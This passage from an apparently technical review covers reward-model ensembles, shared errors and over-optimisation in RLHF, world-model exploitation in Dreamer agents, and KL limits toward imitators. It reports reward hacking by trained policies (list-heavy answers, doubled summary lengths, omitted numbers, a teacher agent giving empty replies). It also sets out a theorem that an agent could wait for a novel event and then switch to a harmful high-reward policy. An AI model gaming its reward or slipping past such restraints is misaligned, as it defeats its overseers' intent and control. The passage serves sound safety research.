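where disagreement is the variance between the models' scores, leaving aside any constant offsets between them. With four models and σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 increases the variance of the mean's error from 0.25 to 0.925 and reduces disagreement from 0.75 to 0.075. The ensemble therefore looks most certain when averaging has removed the least error.

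Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the model's error, so the scores stay the same if the true quality is higher and every model's error is lower by the same amount. If every model scores lists highly, people may really like lists, or the models may all overrate them. Only evidence about quality from outside the scores can show which is true.

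Errors shared across an ensemble become more harmful as the search covers more answers. If the errors are Gaussian and their mean over the ensemble has variance v, choosing the best of K answers overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With K = 32 and independent errors of variance 1, going from four models to 100 lowers this bound from 1.3 to 0.26. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound falls only from 2.1 to 1.9.

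### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in the table. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges so that every answer had a known true score. This model labelled pairs of answers, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. All five started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

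In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising the variance prevented over-optimisation entirely, but using the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy away from answers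 that only some of the models scored too highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They finetuned each model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in finetuning.

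The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. When one model picked an answer, models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate it, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower.

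Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a summary chosen by best-of-n sampling beat one from the original language model. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in finetuning, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles with varied pretraining also showed the least over-optimisation. Whether the members' scores were combined by mean, median or a more conservative rule usually made little difference.

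Any such rule requires the models' scores to be comparable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted preference, so two models' scores could differ by 5 even though they predict the same preferences. Part of the variance could therefore reflect arbitrary offsets. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores near zero.

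Even the more diverse ensembles allowed some reward hacking. A dialogue assistant began writing about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained on individual reward models changed in the same ways, so averaging the models' scores could not remove the incentive. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moved the answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. They expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness.

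The two studies disagree partly about what counts as success. Both found that ensembles improve results, but Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty to eliminate over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. They took both their labels and their final scores from the same neural network, whose preferences may be easier for smaller networks to learn than people's. Eisenstein and colleagues mainly used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data to judge results, but a separate language model not trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

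### How independent the evaluators are

Using models from different companies might seem a better way to obtain independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine large language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

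$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx 2.18$$

effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case in 1,000. Even unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time.

The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in question difficulty, including some questions that were ambiguous even to people, explained only a small part of the gap. Across four datasets, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of it. Kohli's test involved no optimisation, so the models shared these errors even before any policy was optimised against them.

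Afrin and Shihab measured the effect of such errors on selection. In one audit, four reward models provided only about 1.5 models' worth of independent information. In another, a small language model generated 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and up to five evaluators were used to choose among them. Selecting by the mean of all five gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. None of the more elaborate rules was clearly better than the mean.

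The ensemble of five evaluators still helped. It chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did on average, and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen solution by less. The generator solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

Unlike open-ended questions, mathematics also has checkable answers, which supply the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires. When they tried two separate evaluators as standards of quality, the correlation between the two was 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An unreliable standard is a problem because its noise looks the same as an error shared by every member of the ensemble.

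### Penalising variance during training

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ensemble rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary that moves weight toward the lowest-scoring members, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from the original weights. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathrm{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

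where the expectation is over the members. For large β this is the mean, and for β near zero it is the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used.

Suppose eight members give a score of 2 and two give −1. The mean is 1.4, and the formula gives 0.43 for β = 1 and −0.84 for β = 0.1. For the same β values, the bell-curve version gives 0.68 and −5.8, respectively. Since −5.8 is far below any member's score, a variance penalty can be much too pessimistic when the scores don't follow a bell curve. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, with a typical relative error of 71% for five members.

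If every member gives the same score c, the formula returns c for every value of β, so no rule in this family can lower a score that all members agree on. Hahami and colleagues therefore require the variance to track true epistemic uncertainty, but their derivation cannot guarantee that it does.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use the variance to set the strength of the KL penalty. For an answer y to a prompt x, their training objective is

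$$\hat R(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where R̂ is the estimated reward, σ² its variance, π the policy and π₀ the reference policy. The policy can depart freely from the reference where the reward estimate is certain, and stays closer where it is not. In a simulated problem with three actions, this approach reduced the chance of doing worse than the reference policy from 39% to 0.15%.

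They then trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with the ordinary objective and 80 with the new one. An ensemble of ten reward models supplied the scores and variances, and a larger reward model evaluated the trained policies. The proportion of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 29% with the ordinary objective to 5% with the new one. The average reward rose from 0.31 to 0.34, but the difference was not significant.

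Six further comparisons used other language models and also showed lower risk, but they were easier tests. Banerjee and colleagues drew a random reward from a range of scores supplied by a language model and defined the midpoint of that range as the true reward, so the errors averaged zero by construction. Their theory also assumes that errors average zero and are independent between answers, which rules out a systematic preference for lists or length. If an ensemble's members shared such a preference, their low variance would weaken the KL penalty on the answers they overrated.

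Better calibration on ordinary data does not remove this problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several uncertainty methods for reward models and finds that the size of the underlying model and its initial weights matter most, and that starting from weights already tuned to predict rewards helps. It measures accuracy and calibration on preference data, so it does not show which method best withstands optimisation.

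*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a conformal reward model, partly because ensembles take a lot of compute to run during language-model training. But it warns that training moves the policy's answers outside the reward model's training distribution, where a conformal guarantee may not hold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate, meant to detect unfamiliar answers, from the score in best-of-n sampling. Such an estimate could in principle catch an error that ensemble members share if it rose with distance from the training data, as a Gaussian process's variance does.

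### Low uncertainty in imagined trajectories

Some reinforcement learning agents train inside a learned model of their environment. Dreamer, a widely used family of such methods, compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed. It learns to predict the next latent state and trains the policy on trajectories predicted this way. A policy can exploit errors in this model much as a language model exploits errors in a reward model, so researchers often use an ensemble's disagreement about the next latent state to detect these errors.

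Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether this works over long trajectories. They used four simulated control tasks, in which the agent had to balance a pole or make a simple body run or hop:

1. For each task, they trained a Dreamer-style model five times, each with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state.
2. They chose ten familiar starting states, with the lowest disagreement, and ten unfamiliar ones, with the highest.
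3. From each state, they generated ten imagined trajectories of 50 steps.
4. They replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions with the imagined ones.

The error in the body positions grew during the imagined trajectories, but the ensemble's disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low when the trajectories started from familiar states, and when they started from unfamiliar states it began high but quickly fell to the same level. In a separate comparison across many random starting states, the model systematically predicted more reward than the actions earned in the simulator.

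Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attraction toward latent states that are common in the training data. Suppose a robot is falling, but the model wrongly predicts that it recovers its stride. The following steps then look like ordinary running, which every member of the ensemble predicts well. Their low disagreement correctly reflects that running usually leads to more running, but it doesn't measure whether the real robot is still upright. If the common states are also those of a successful runner, the model will overestimate the reward.

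When states are selected for their high disagreement, that disagreement will probably fall somewhat later, even without this attraction. This selection effect cannot explain why the position error grew while disagreement stayed low. Poor decoding of the latent states probably does not explain it either, because trajectories that started from familiar states and received fresh observations at each step stayed accurate.

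The evidence for the attraction is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots that Berger and colleagues describe as qualitative. They contrast this with an ensemble that predicts a robot's physical state directly. When that ensemble started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its members continued to disagree strongly, so the error was visible. They did not test whether penalising disagreement would improve a Dreamer policy, but their results suggest that the penalty would have little effect late in an imagined trajectory, when the error is largest.

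### A reference policy that permits too much

A reference policy can fail as a restraint because its uncertainty is high, whereas reward models and world models fail when theirs is too low. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues consider an agent with a flawed reward, which it could nearly maximise only by behaving harmfully. A KL penalty toward a trusted demonstrator would prevent actions the demonstrator never takes, but in practice designers have only a model that imitates the demonstrator.

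Keeping an agent close to an imitator does not guarantee that it stays close to the demonstrator, because a good imitator must leave some probability on actions it cannot rule out. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitation is close. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes takes that action.

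Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computable rule for predicting behaviour and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, so simple rules start with more weight. It then updates these weights on the demonstrator's recorded actions. The theorem applies when an event E occurs that has never happened before. For any value v below the highest the agent could expect to achieve, it proves that some policy exceeds v while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a limit set by

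$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d$$

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, U is the agent's utility function, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The limit covers the rest of the agent's lifetime.

The proof pairs every predictive rule with a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the demonstrator will follow the high-reward policy. Describing this change takes at most Δ extra bits, so the variant's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original rule. Data from before E can't change this ratio, because the two rules have made identical predictions. When E occurs, the imitator therefore still gives the high-reward policy a weight of at least 2^(−Δ), and the divergence is at most Δ bits. If Δ were 100, this limit would be about 69 nats, the unit used for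 KL divergence so far. Averaged over a million actions, the divergence would be at most about 0.00007 nats per action.

More demonstrations help very little. They help only by making unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could wait for such an event and then switch to the high-reward policy. The theorem shows that a KL limit would have to be fairly tight to exclude this policy, but it does not imply that every agent will find it.

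No real system can run this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. The agent learned to give mostly empty replies, which tended to produce neutral silence from the student and a moderate reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a few replies were empty, Mixtral predicted more of them.

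A separate language model judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent's typical conversations should be at most about 22,000 times as likely to come from the agent as from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of it.

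The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget can be enough for a lasting switch to simple, unhelpful behaviour. It does not test whether high-reward policies are generally simple, which is a separate step in the argument. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and a silent teacher is a mild failure. Still, the result suggests limiting the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token, since averaging over a long conversation can make a large initial change look small.

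### Asking for help when uncertain

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible predictive rules and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help. The table shows a case with two rules and two possible actions.

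| | Action A | Action B | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar state, first rule | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Familiar state, second rule | 0.85 | 0.15 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| New state, first rule | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| New state, second rule | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the set contains the demonstrator's true rule, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The set can be made large enough to contain the true rule with any chosen probability below 1. Requests for help become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

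Like the ideal imitator, the method is impossible to compute exactly, and nobody has yet tested a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set of plausible rules. But they hesitate to recommend it for systems that could cause a catastrophe, unless the designers have good reason to believe that the ensemble covers every important possibility. If every member wrongly gave a dangerous action a probability of 0.3, the lowest probability would also be 0.3. A system using an ensemble with shared errors would therefore fail to ask for help when help was most needed.

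The theorem and the evidence that a reference policy should have a wide variance away from its demonstrations address different aims, though they seem to conflict. On the door-opening task, the reward measured what the designers wanted, and a wide variance let the agent improve on an unsupported extrapolation. This freedom is useful if the agent's critic is right, but it becomes dangerous when the critic has learned from a flawed reward.

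A narrow variance would not make the agent safe either, because it would hold the agent to an extrapolated action that the demonstrator might never take. The underlying problem is that an ordinary policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so when the policy is uncertain about what the demonstrator would do, it spreads probability over many actions and the agent may take any of them. The pessimistic imitator avoids this by withholding probability from actions when it is uncertain about the demonstrator, but it also loses much of the independent exploration that made the wide variance useful.
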